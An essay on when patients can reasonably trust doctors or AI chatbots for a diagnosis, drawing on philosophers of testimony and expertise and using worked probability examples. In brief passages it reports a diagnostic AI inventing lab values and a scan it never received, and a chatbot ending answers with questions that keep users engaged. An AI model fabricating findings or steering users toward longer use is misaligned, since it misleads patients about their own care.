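# Trusting human experts and AI systems: blind trust, checking, and the consistency of diagnoses

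## What is blind trust, and what would it mean to check a diagnosis?

People take most of their medical beliefs from others. Philosophers use the word "deference" for believing something because a better-placed source says so. Patients have long deferred to doctors, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also described their symptoms to an AI system. In both cases, patients ask because they lack medical knowledge, and they need that knowledge to judge the diagnosis they get. Philosophers who study testimony and expertise ask when deferring is reasonable despite this difficulty. Medical researchers have measured how often doctors and AI systems get a diagnosis right, and whether they stick to it when they should not.

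One night in 2017, Matthew Williams, a software engineer, woke with a sharp pain in his abdomen. Doctors at an emergency clinic told him he was probably constipated, gave him laxatives and sent him home. Within hours the pain was worse and he was vomiting. At a hospital, a CT scan showed a cecal volvulus, a twist in the bowel that cuts off the digestive tract, and surgeons removed about six feet of his intestines. For years afterwards many foods made him ill, and none of the eight clinicians he saw could tell him why. In 2023 he typed his surgical history and his worst foods into ChatGPT. The reply listed three possible triggers, including one he had never heard of: oxalate, a compound in spinach, almonds and chocolate that the missing parts of his gut would normally have helped to break down. A nutritionist designed a diet that took oxalate into account, his symptoms improved, and he later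 said he trusted AI more than doctors.

Williams's story doesn't show how often chatbots give good answers. That would require counting everyone who asked, including the people a chatbot misled, whose stories are also easy to find. One sixty-year-old man replaced table salt with bromide after ChatGPT suggested it, and within months he was in an emergency room with paranoia and a bromide level hundreds of times above normal. Williams's comparison is also uneven, because the clinic's doctors were assessing a pain a few hours old, while ChatGPT had a completed surgical history and a list of foods to work from. The case is still useful because it involves separate acts that each need their own justification: Williams accepted one diagnosis on a doctor's word, saw a scan overturn it, and years later drew a conclusion about AI in general from one good answer.

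### Why Hardwig called it blind

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) imagines an extreme version of the patient's position: a layperson who has not done the expert's inquiry, could not do it competently, cannot assess the evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that this person can still rationally believe the expert if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, so would be most beliefs in any complex society, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

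These reasons are odd because they concern the doctor and not the bowel. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the diagnosis, since learning that the doctor has a medical case for it doesn't make that case any stronger. This is debatable, because a statistician would count a reliable doctor's verdict as evidence, and Hardwig grants in a footnote that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means. It is harder to dispute his fallback claim that the patient's reasons depend on the doctor's, and that somebody in the chain must have looked at the patient.

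Hardwig's practical advice is that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the problem. They may raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether an objection is any good. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm it. Asking other doctors helps, but the patient is still relying on experts. Hardwig allows one exception, which is that patients may refuse to defer because of the expert's situation or character, such as a stake in the outcome or a habit of covering for colleagues.

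The word "blind" comes from a later paper by Hardwig (1991). Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that Hardwig first calls trust "at least partially blind" there and then drops the qualifier. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, explains that trust is blind because a person's knowledge can rest on reasons that only somebody else has. But Kappel also thinks Hardwig had a harder case in mind, in which the members of a research team lack sufficient evidence even that their colleagues have done their part properly. Nearly every patient lacks the doctor's reasons, and that alone makes trust blind in Hardwig's weaker sense. Blind trust in the full sense is deference without the source's reasons and also without evidence that the source is reliable, though a patient can do something about the missing evidence.

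### A default right to believe, and Goldman's reply

Some philosophers hold that trust doesn't require such evidence. Tyler Burge proposed in 1993 that a person may accept what someone presents as true, so long as it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. A year later, Richard Foley defended what he called "fundamental authority", the similar view that other people's opinions deserve some weight even when we know nothing about their reliability. In *Self-Trust*, Foley bases this view on people's trust in their own minds, which he argues extends to others. Goldman notes that the argument also depends on other people being similar to oneself, a premise that would need fresh support before anyone applied it to a language model.

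Some philosophers defend a default right to believe what we are told because the alternative looks too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the answer, and so does a small child who believes a parent, though neither has checked anything. The standard objection is that such a right permits gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. On the default view, a reader with no particular reason to doubt the blogger's post would be justified in believing it. Medicine poses a further difficulty for the default view. The encyclopedia's older entry of the same title (2006) builds its case from simple exchanges about the time or the way to a petrol station. It deliberately sets aside speakers with expert knowledge or a professional duty to be accurate, and a doctor giving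 a diagnosis has both.

Goldman's own objection is that a default right to believe a speaker fails when it is most needed. If two experts contradict each other, the listener has a default right to believe each of them but cannot believe both. Information about the speakers settles such cases. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. You may well believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

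Goldman argues against Hardwig that a novice can lack all of an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Hardwig's own formula of 1985 is close to this, and they mainly disagree about how strong those other reasons can get. Hardwig expects a layperson's questions to expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman sets out five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, though he admits that such evidence is not easy to get. He seems to have the stronger argument where someone has recorded the expert's success rate, since reading it takes no medical training. Hardwig would object that the patient then depends on whoever recorded it.

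Kappel suggests an intermediate position, in which trust can be a disposition to believe a source without working through any inference. Such trust can still yield knowledge if it is discriminating and gives way when warning signs appear. On that view, a patient who accepts "probably constipated" at midnight has not yet done anything wrong, but it would be a mistake to keep accepting it after hours of vomiting.

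### Relying on a source and checking it

Philosophers mean more than this by trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes it as reliance plus some further factor, though philosophers disagree about what that factor is. For Annette Baier, the difference is that a person you trusted can betray you, while an alarm clock you relied on can only disappoint you. In Richard Holton's account, to rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen, which you can do even if you have doubts. Past some point, the more closely I watch you, the less I trust you, but monitoring doesn't undermine reliance. Whether an AI system can be trusted in the full sense is disputed, but a patient deciding how much to believe a diagnosis only needs to settle how far to rely on it.

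There are two ways to check a diagnosis. Checking the source means gathering evidence about how reliable a doctor or AI system is in general. Checking the answer means testing one particular diagnosis against facts, such as a scan or the later course of the illness. The hospital's CT scan checked an answer. It showed that the clinic had been wrong about Williams, but gave very little evidence of whether its doctors are usually wrong. When checking the source, a patient who finds that it has been right in 90 of 100 comparable cases, and knows nothing else, can be 90 percent confident in its diagnosis but cannot tell whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong. That confidence also depends on the cases being comparable, because a record built on tidy written cases may not predict how well the source will diagnose a frightened person describing a stomach ache.

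ChatGPT's suggestion about oxalate passed a rough test, since Williams got better on the diet. From that one answer he drew a conclusion about the source, that AI deserves more trust than doctors. One success is only the start of a track record. Some checks on an answer need no expertise. Williams could feel for himself that the pain was getting worse, though that check involved a delay.

### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

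Diagnosis starts with the history, which is the patient's own account and the doctor's questions about it. Early details suggest a short list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, called the differential diagnosis. *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking* describes how these hypotheses then steer what the doctor asks, examines and tests. The doctor may therefore never ask about a condition that isn't on the list. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) treats a working diagnosis as either one condition or a list of this kind, open to refinement as information comes in, and says doctors should tell patients how uncertain it is.

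*Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* also treats the differential as a set of probabilities. Each new finding shifts those probabilities according to how well each condition would explain it. The invented figures below are for a patient like Williams whose pain worsens sharply, with vomiting, a few hours after the first visit.

| Possible cause | Probability at first visit | Chance of this worsening if it is the cause | Probability afterwards |
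|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 80% | 5% | 26% |
| Appendicitis | 15% | 50% | 48% |
| Twisted bowel | 5% | 80% | 26% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two middle columns in that row, divided by the total of the three products (Bayes' rule). The probability of the leading diagnosis has fallen from 80 percent to 26 percent. The doctor should also be less sure overall. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, rises from 0.88 to 1.52 bits. New information reduces uncertainty on average, but a finding that counts against the leading diagnosis often increases it for a while, and the sensible response is another test. Settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence is an error that the medical literature calls premature closure. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes a cycle of forming, testing and refining a hypothesis, but few doctors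 do the arithmetic, and clinicians mostly rely on rules of thumb.

### How a language model produces one

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting answer is a sample, one of many answers the model could have produced to the same question.

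A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word is "appendicitis" with probability 60 percent, "constipation" with 30 and "volvulus" with 10. These probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19 percent at temperature 2. Near zero, the model picks the most probable word almost every time, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when the top scores are very close. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and an early difference in that reasoning can lead to a different diagnosis.

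The model's input is the text of the conversation, which consists of the user's messages, its own earlier replies, any uploaded files, and instructions that the company has placed at the top. When a patient asks "are you sure?", that input already contains the first diagnosis. This invites anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. A fresh session, which is a new conversation without the earlier answers, avoids the problem. Doctors have no equivalent because they cannot choose to forget a patient.

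A new chat window may not start a fresh session, because several chat products store notes or past conversations and feed them into later ones. Jorie Bresnahan used ChatGPT to follow her ninety-five-year-old mother's hospital care, and found that it apparently attributed to her mother some of Bresnahan's own conditions, which she had asked about before. Nobody established the cause, but stored memory can produce this kind of mix-up. To get a second diagnosis that isn't influenced by the first, a user has to turn memory off or use a temporary chat that ignores it, and leave the first diagnosis out of the new question. The second diagnosis still comes from the same model, with any errors it learned in training.

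### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is agreement with the truth, while consistency is giving the same answer to the same case, either by one source on two occasions or by two sources. A source can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a doctor who diagnosed every abdominal pain as constipation would be perfectly consistent, but wrong whenever the pain had another cause.

A patient can learn more from inconsistency. If two answers to one case contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so counting contradictions gives a minimum error rate. For example, if a source diagnoses each of 100 cases twice and its two answers conflict in 30 of them, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 15 percent. The patient can work this out without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. The same method can't give a maximum error rate, because the answers in the other 70 cases could all be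 right or all be wrong.

The count depends on what qualifies as the same case and as the same answer. In 2025 a physician gave Williams's story to CaBot, a diagnostic system that Harvard researchers had built on OpenAI's o3 model. Given a loose outline, CaBot produced a presentation full of invented laboratory values, included a CT scan it had never received, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. Given the hospital doctors' formal summary, it diagnosed an obstruction of the small intestine, possibly due to a twist or a hernia, and advised involving surgeons early. Because CaBot was working from different text each time, the change in diagnosis cannot count as a failure to repeat an answer. Neither diagnosis was quite right, since the twist was in the large intestine, but a surgeon acting on the obstruction diagnosis would have found it.

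## How can someone without expertise judge a doctor or an AI system?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can test another's claim to be a doctor. Goldman sees this as an early version of his own problem, in which a novice faces two experts who contradict each other. He defines a novice as someone who has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and who must choose between the experts without becoming one. Today one of the two may be an AI system. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient's abdominal pain as constipation, but a chatbot's diagnosis is appendicitis. The patient knows too little about either condition to judge between them.

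A second doctor could judge the first by comparing each diagnosis with her own. Philosophers call this calibration, and a patient can't do it. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice judge experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

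Goldman wrote about human experts, but much of his problem also applies to AI. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that people may rely on an AI system whose workings they can't see, much as they defer to a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow, if they have some other way to establish that it deserves trust. However, another doctor can usually follow the doctor's reasoning, whereas Ross notes that possibly nobody understands how each piece of data contributed to the output of the most complex AI models.

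### Claims that a novice can check later

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Sometimes a patient can't assess a diagnosis because they don't know the term, as with "cecal volvulus". More often they understand the diagnosis, as with "your appendix is inflamed", but still can't tell whether it is true.

The same statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether that was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, even without knowing what it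 is. Goldman thinks the same reasoning applies to medical treatment. There are tens of thousands of medicines, so a doctor who repeatedly picks one that helps is probably not guessing.

A doctor's success is harder to judge than an astronomer's, because many complaints go away by themselves. Goldman requires that treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient never sees how the illness would have gone without treatment. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives a similar example about cars. If your new brake pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, a smooth recovery from an appendix operation doesn't show that the appendix was inflamed. A pathologist could find out by examining the removed appendix, but then the patient is relying on another expert.

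### Arguments and polish

A layperson can learn from an expert's argument by following it, but most of the premises depend on specialist knowledge. The doctoral thesis *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* (2022) describes a physician explaining to a cancer patient how she chose the drugs, doses and timings. If an explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence, the patient probably can't recognise it as such.

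The other way is to watch the experts argue and infer which of them knows more. If one expert can answer every objection and the other can answer none, Goldman counts that as some evidence for the first. Quick, smooth replies might add a little, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Levy thinks even this gives too much weight to how experts argue. He expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

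Grundmann (2025), in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, describes a German television talk show from January 2019 in which two professors disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were harmful at levels around the legal limit. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. He had argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would be dead within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited study after study. The audience didn't know what to think, though Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Most scientists in the field agreed with the epidemiologist.

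A polished answer is even weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from an AI system. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies Goldman's criteria to language models and argues that this criterion fails for them. Human experts often stay silent when they have no reply they could defend, so a quick reply is some evidence that they have one, whereas a language model can reply quickly to almost anything. DuVall slightly overstates the contrast, since models do sometimes decline to answer or express doubt, but the basic point seems right. Patients can test this by asking the chatbot to argue for constipation instead, because the new argument will usually read just as well as the old one.

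Patients can better judge the exoteric parts of an argument, which don't take expertise to check. They know their age, their past operations and when the pain began, so they can notice if the argument gets these wrong. For example, anyone who had typed in the outline of Williams's case could have noticed that CaBot invented a CT scan.

### Agreement and credentials

Goldman argues that when two more doctors also diagnose appendicitis, their agreement is further reason to believe it only if they would have noticed had the first doctor been wrong. He uses Bayes' rule to prove that when a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives a novice no additional reason to believe him. So a doctor who examines the patient afresh adds more evidence than one who reads the first doctor's notes and agrees.

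DuVall counts agreement as a strength of language models, because a model trained on a vast body of text will mostly repeat whatever consensus the text contains. But this puts the model in roughly the same position as the guru's followers. If a chatbot's account of appendicitis matches the textbooks, a patient can be fairly confident of getting the textbook view, but has hardly any more reason to think the textbooks are right. There is also no consensus about what is wrong with a particular patient until several people have looked at the case, so agreement helps more with general questions, such as which symptoms call for a scan, than with a diagnosis.

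Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A medical licence is quick to check and lets a patient draw on the judgment of many doctors at once. But it only sets a minimum standard, and people can keep their qualifications after their judgment declines. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. A whole profession can also lack the expertise its credentials imply. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who accused mental health professionals of this.

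AI systems have nothing close to a medical licence. A model can pass a medical exam, but examiners write those exams for people who also spend years treating patients under supervision. Regulators approve some diagnostic software for a stated use, such as reading one type of scan, but this is far narrower than permission to practise medicine. DuVall observes that experts can vouch for a language model only by checking its answers. Those checks amount to a short track record, and its value depends on how many answers the experts checked and how they chose them.

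### Interests

Evidence about conflicts of interest is often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt someone, but as Grundmann says, not having one doesn't make them an expert.

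It helps to know which advice a doctor's own interests favour. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery, so their advice *not* to operate deserves extra weight. Fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors to order more tests. It also gives them a personal reason not to miss a case of appendicitis, since they could lose a court case or even their licence.

Unlike a surgeon, a chatbot's owner earns nothing from an operation, which is an advantage. But the company wants people to keep using its product, which gives it a reason to make the answers agreeable and the conversations long. DuVall notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tends to end its answers with questions that keep the user engaged. The owner could also train a model to favour certain answers, and patients would be unlikely to notice. Companies behind general chatbots commonly disclaim medical advice in their terms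 of use, and when a chatbot misses a diagnosis, it is less clear who would pay compensation than when a doctor does.

Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares than about one expert's bias, because the other experts a novice might consult will have it too. A popular AI model raises a similar problem, since a flaw in its training can affect everyone who asks it about the same condition.

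### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, and AI systems have an advantage here. Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases with known answers and publish the score. Hospitals seldom publish an individual doctor's diagnostic record, and often nobody has compiled one. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what the illness was.

A success rate is a more precise estimate when it comes from more cases. If a doctor got 18 of 20 recorded cases right, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 percent. For a model that got 1,800 of 2,000 right, the range is about 89 to 91 percent (both are 95 percent confidence intervals). The model's range applies only to similar cases and the version that researchers tested. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, and the patient may not know which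 version wrote the answer. A doctor's abilities also change, but usually more slowly.

Goldman offers a partial remedy for when novices have no track record to check. If they can verify that a few experts are good, they can reasonably infer that the people those experts trained are good too, and they can ask the verified experts about others. Patients come to trust a young doctor from a respected hospital in roughly this way. Inferring that an AI model is good because its predecessor was is less reliable, because the company may have changed the data, the training method or both.

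A long record can also mislead in less obvious ways. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates their beliefs with some random error, and gives some weight to the beliefs of colleagues with the best records. A scientist's record, which everyone can see, is their average score for predicting the next toss. Someone who predicts a 30 percent chance of heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

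This community was less accurate on average than one in which all the scientists relied only on their own tosses, and being sought for advice was a much less reliable sign of accuracy. Early on, some scientists had good records through luck, and their mistaken beliefs spread. Once most scientists held similar beliefs, they also made similar predictions, so nobody could use the records to tell the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone.

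Huang modelled scientists who learn from each other, so the result doesn't apply directly to patients, who can read a doctor's record without changing the doctor's beliefs. But the warning about early luck still applies to patients, and to Williams's single success with ChatGPT. The simulation also weakens the case for simply asking doctors whom they would consult, because the doctors they favour may owe their reputation partly to a lucky start.

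DuVall concludes that a language model could in principle meet eight of eleven criteria drawn from Goldman, Grundmann and the philosopher Carlo Martini, and so count as a credible expert within a domain. But DuVall's threshold is low, because a model that already counts as an expert needs to meet only one of the eleven to be minimally credible. Patients also can't judge how strongly to believe a diagnosis from the number of criteria met, and a measured success rate on cases like theirs is a much better guide.

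### Do novices overreach?

Levy thinks novices know too little to choose between experts using Goldman's criteria. Experts sometimes pass judgment in a field that isn't theirs, as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns are worth their economic cost. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing", and such judgments are usually unreliable. Levy argues that novices do much the same thing when they apply Goldman's criteria, and they know even less than the trespassing experts. For example, to tell whether experts' agreement is independent enough, novices would need to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. All scientists rely heavily on colleagues, and the right amount varies from field to field.

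He accepts that people use these criteria but thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both check credentials equally carefully, so if the first person ends up with better beliefs, it is because they started from better sources.

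Levy would therefore make the outward signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, instead of trying to teach novices to pick experts. For instance, reliable news sources should reach more people, and genuine experts should be easier to find than charlatans. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that arose when buyers and sellers no longer knew each other. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they might abuse.

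Levy's objection is strongest for the disputes he mostly writes about, such as climate change, where organised groups work hard to imitate the signs of expertise. It is weaker for a diagnosis such as appendicitis, because nobody campaigns to spread doubt about one patient's case and the truth often comes out within days. Levy also grants that track records can help with everyday choices such as picking a mechanic.

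The comparison with trespassing is also weaker than it looks. Levy defines trespassers as people who reach a conclusion by assessing the evidence themselves rather than relying on testimony. A patient who looks up a licence or a published success rate isn't assessing evidence about the appendix. Levy would answer that interpreting those signs also takes expertise. He is probably right about independence and subtle biases, but comparing two success rates on similar cases takes much less expertise.

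Grundmann's chapter, though not a reply to Levy, suggests another answer. He wants laypeople to trust members of the scientific community at first, to withdraw that trust if they learn of fraud or suppressed dissent, and otherwise to follow the majority view among them. Viewers of the German debate could have learned from Wikipedia that Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, while his opponent was an active researcher on their effects. Levy could fairly say that these viewers would only be extending their trust in Wikipedia and in science. Even so, they would have been better placed to decide whom to believe than viewers who trusted the livelier speaker.

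Levy's proposal and Goldman's list can also be combined, particularly for AI. Fluent writing is the sign of expertise patients see most easily in a chatbot, but all the leading models produce it. A success rate reported for the exact version, by a tester the company doesn't pay, would be a much better sign.

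## Should a more reliable source's verdict replace your own judgement?

Doctors' track records are often missing, but suppose a patient finds one showing that their doctor is right 90 percent of the time on cases like theirs. The patient has read a good deal about abdominal pain and would be right 70 percent of the time. The doctor diagnoses appendicitis, but the patient thinks it is constipation, because laxatives cured a similar pain last year. Philosophers mostly agree that the patient should give the doctor's verdict a lot of weight, but they disagree about what the patient should do with their own reasons, such as last year's pain.

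The doctor is an epistemic authority for this patient, meaning a source in a much better position than the patient to find the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022) writes in *Epistemic Authority* that someone who is right 80 percent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons on the question, while on the total evidence view, you should weigh it together with them.

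### The case for replacing your reasons

The preemption view grew out of Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz thought that a legitimate authority's commands replace the reasons people would otherwise act on, and that authority over belief works similarly. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski developed the idea into a general account of belief. In her version, which Jäger quotes, an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". She adds that replacing reasons doesn't mean ignoring them. The patient can still remember last year's pain, but should stop using it to decide what is wrong this year.

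Her main argument is about track records. You will make as many mistakes as the authority if you always adopt the authority's view, and more if you sometimes prefer your own. Suppose that in the patient's case there are only two possible diagnoses, that they are equally likely at the start, and that the patient's errors are independent of the doctor's. In 100 such cases, the average results would be as follows.

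| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agrees with doctor | 63 | 3 |
| Patient disagrees with doctor | 27 | 7 |

A patient who always follows the doctor ends up with the right diagnosis in 90 cases. If the patient instead sides with themselves in a random half of the disagreements, the total falls to 80. To do better than 90, the patient would have to recognise some of the seven cases in which they are right and the doctor is wrong, and nothing in the example helps them do that.

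Arnon Keren offers a different argument. When one person tells another something, the speaker invites the listener to trust them, and trusting someone involves giving up precautions against their being wrong. A patient who still weighs their own reasons is taking such a precaution, so they don't fully trust the doctor. Jäger replies that this only describes what complete trust would involve, not whether it is reasonable, and that because trust comes in degrees, the patient can give up some precautions and keep others.

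### What your own judgement adds

Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger reject preemption as a general rule. Lackey thinks it is never the right response. Jäger and Dormandy allow it in some situations, for example when you have no idea what the answer is and know that the authority is highly reliable.

The table also shows that the doctor is more likely to be right when the patient agrees, which preemption ignores. They disagree in 34 cases, and the doctor is right in 27 of them, or 79 percent. They agree in 66 cases, and the doctor is right in 63 of those, or 95 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same figures. Taken separately, the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the doctor and 7 to 3 for the patient, so the odds that the doctor is right become 21 to 1 when they agree and 27 to 7 when they disagree. A patient who follows the preemption view would be 90 percent confident either way,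 but that figure is the average over all the cases, and the patient knows whether they and the doctor agree in this one.

Even so, appendicitis is the more likely diagnosis on both views, whether or not the patient agrees. The views lead to different actions only when the decision depends on how confident the patient is. Suppose the patient would accept an operation if they were 85 percent confident in the diagnosis, but would want a scan first if they were any less confident. On the preemption view, they should have the operation whether or not they had independently reached the same diagnosis. On the total evidence view, they should ask for the scan if they had independently thought it was constipation.

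The gap widens when the patient has evidence that the doctor never saw. Suppose a new test result is twelve times as likely with constipation as with appendicitis. A patient who took preemption literally would still put the probability of appendicitis at 90 percent. Combining the result with the doctor's verdict alone changes the odds of appendicitis from 9:1 to 9:12, a probability of 43 percent, so constipation is now more likely. If the patient had also thought it was constipation before the test, the probability of appendicitis falls to 24 percent, and if they had agreed with the doctor, it is 64 percent.

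All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If the doctor and the patient both think of appendicitis because of the same misleading symptom, their agreement is weaker evidence than the 95 percent figure suggests. Preemptionists have a related worry that the patient will count the same reasons twice, because the doctor has probably considered them already. Jäger answers that the patient has learned something new, namely that the doctor believes the diagnosis partly for the same reason. That is true, but whether the patient should become more confident depends on what the doctor told them. If the doctor gave an accurate probability that already took account of everything the patient knows, the patient has nothing to add. But if the doctor only named a disease, the patient's own facts may still indicate whether the case was clear or borderline.

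### How preemptionists defend the view

Authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that passed one landmark at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him, but he may well have had good reasons for his own plan that the instructor had never considered. If so, replacing them with the instructor's verdict meant losing information.

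Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply with an exception. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but you look up at a clear sky and can't see it, you should obviously trust your eyes. They say that once you have a method at least as good as the astronomer's, the question is no longer within the astronomer's authority, so you aren't weighing your reasons against an authority's. Jäger points out an odd consequence. If you look up and do see the comet, you have still used a method at least as good as the astronomer's, so the astronomer should lose their authority over you even though you have just confirmed their prediction.

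The exception is also too narrow. It would cover the patient's test result, because evidence of 12 to 1 is stronger than the doctor's verdict at 9 to 1. But suppose the result favoured constipation by only 5 to 1. The exception wouldn't apply to this weaker evidence, so the probability of appendicitis would stay at 90 percent. By Bayes' rule it should drop to 64 percent. Appendicitis would still be more likely than constipation, but a surgeon would surely want to know about the result before operating.

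Lackey's main objection concerns people who grew up in a bad community. Someone raised among white supremacists will choose authorities by that community's standards and sincerely judge them to be reliable. If they then replace their own reasons with what these authorities believe, they have no way to notice the mistake. Jäger answers on the preemptionists' behalf that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must actually be better placed to find the truth, but he admits that this doesn't help someone who has picked the wrong leader. Grundmann suggests that anyone can still check for logical errors, for other authorities who disagree, and for consequences that are false in another field. These checks are useful, but a closed community may hide the people who disagree. The total evidence view has a similar weakness, since a person's own reasons may come from the same community as the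 authority's.

Critics also complain that preemption makes people give up good reasons. If the patient had noticed that the pain moved to the lower right of the abdomen, a typical sign of appendicitis, that observation would no longer be part of why they believe the diagnosis. Zagzebski can say that the patient hasn't forgotten it, though some critics doubt that anyone can keep a good reason in mind without using it. Jäger thinks the larger loss is understanding. Good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasoning goes wrong, which pupils can't do if they have set that reasoning aside. Sarah Wright adds that preemption is bad for authorities too. If a doctor's belief replaces everyone else's reasons, she argues, the doctor may let it replace those reasons in her own thinking, and she would then have no reason to listen when a patient reports something that doesn't fit.

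### Lange's rule for AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies both views to AI systems. He thinks some could be authorities because they are more reliable than their users in a particular domain. Preemption then looks even more attractive than it does with doctors, since an AI system doesn't get tired and may be far more accurate than its user. He also suggests that AI is free of social and economic pressures, but this overlooks the interests of the companies that own it.

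But Lange argues that the objections get stronger too. People who hear that an AI system outperforms doctors may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, when it may never have received them. Entrenchment can also be harder to notice, because software increasingly selects what people read and so shapes the beliefs they would use to check it. And a doctor who gives no reasons could usually reconstruct some, but many AI systems produce results without reasons. A radiologist who replaces her own reading of a scan with such a result no longer has any reasons for her conclusion.

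Lange's claim that AI systems show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning fits image classifiers better than chatbots, since many language models now express doubt and write out long chains of reasoning. But this may not solve the problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see an AI system as humanlike and intellectually superior, and so to defer to it. If so, the reasoning that should help patients find a mistake can also make them less inclined to look for one.

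Lange proposes that users defer by default to an AI system that has earned the status of an authority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

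He presents this as a total evidence view, but the rule works more like preemption with exceptions. If an AI system takes the doctor's place in the earlier example, the patient is much less reliable than the system, so the patient's disagreement doesn't count as a conflict between authorities. If the patient also has no new facts, none of the four conditions applies and they defer. The drop from 90 to 79 percent has no effect under the rule. Ignoring the drop doesn't change which diagnosis the patient should accept, but it matters if they are deciding whether to have a scan before an operation.

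### Can a patient use the four conditions?

A patient could check for a domain mismatch if the system has a stated use. For example, a parent can see that software validated on adult chest scans is outside its domain when the patient is a child. A general chatbot will answer almost any medical question, and its users rarely know which kinds of case it has been tested on. If the rule is read strictly, most questions that patients ask chatbots would then count as a mismatch, and patients who followed the rule would hardly ever defer.

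A patient may notice a glaring sign of unreliability, such as a reference to a scan they never had, but systematic bias only becomes visible across many patients. If a system misses appendicitis in older women twice as often as in young men, each woman sees at most one wrong answer and may never learn that it was wrong. Patients therefore depend on testers to find and publish such patterns.

A disagreement between authorities is much easier to spot, since the patient only has to ask two sources. It is harder to decide whether they are similarly reliable, which is Goldman's problem of choosing between experts again. Lange's rule also only requires the patient to stop deferring, so a patient in pain still has to decide what to do.

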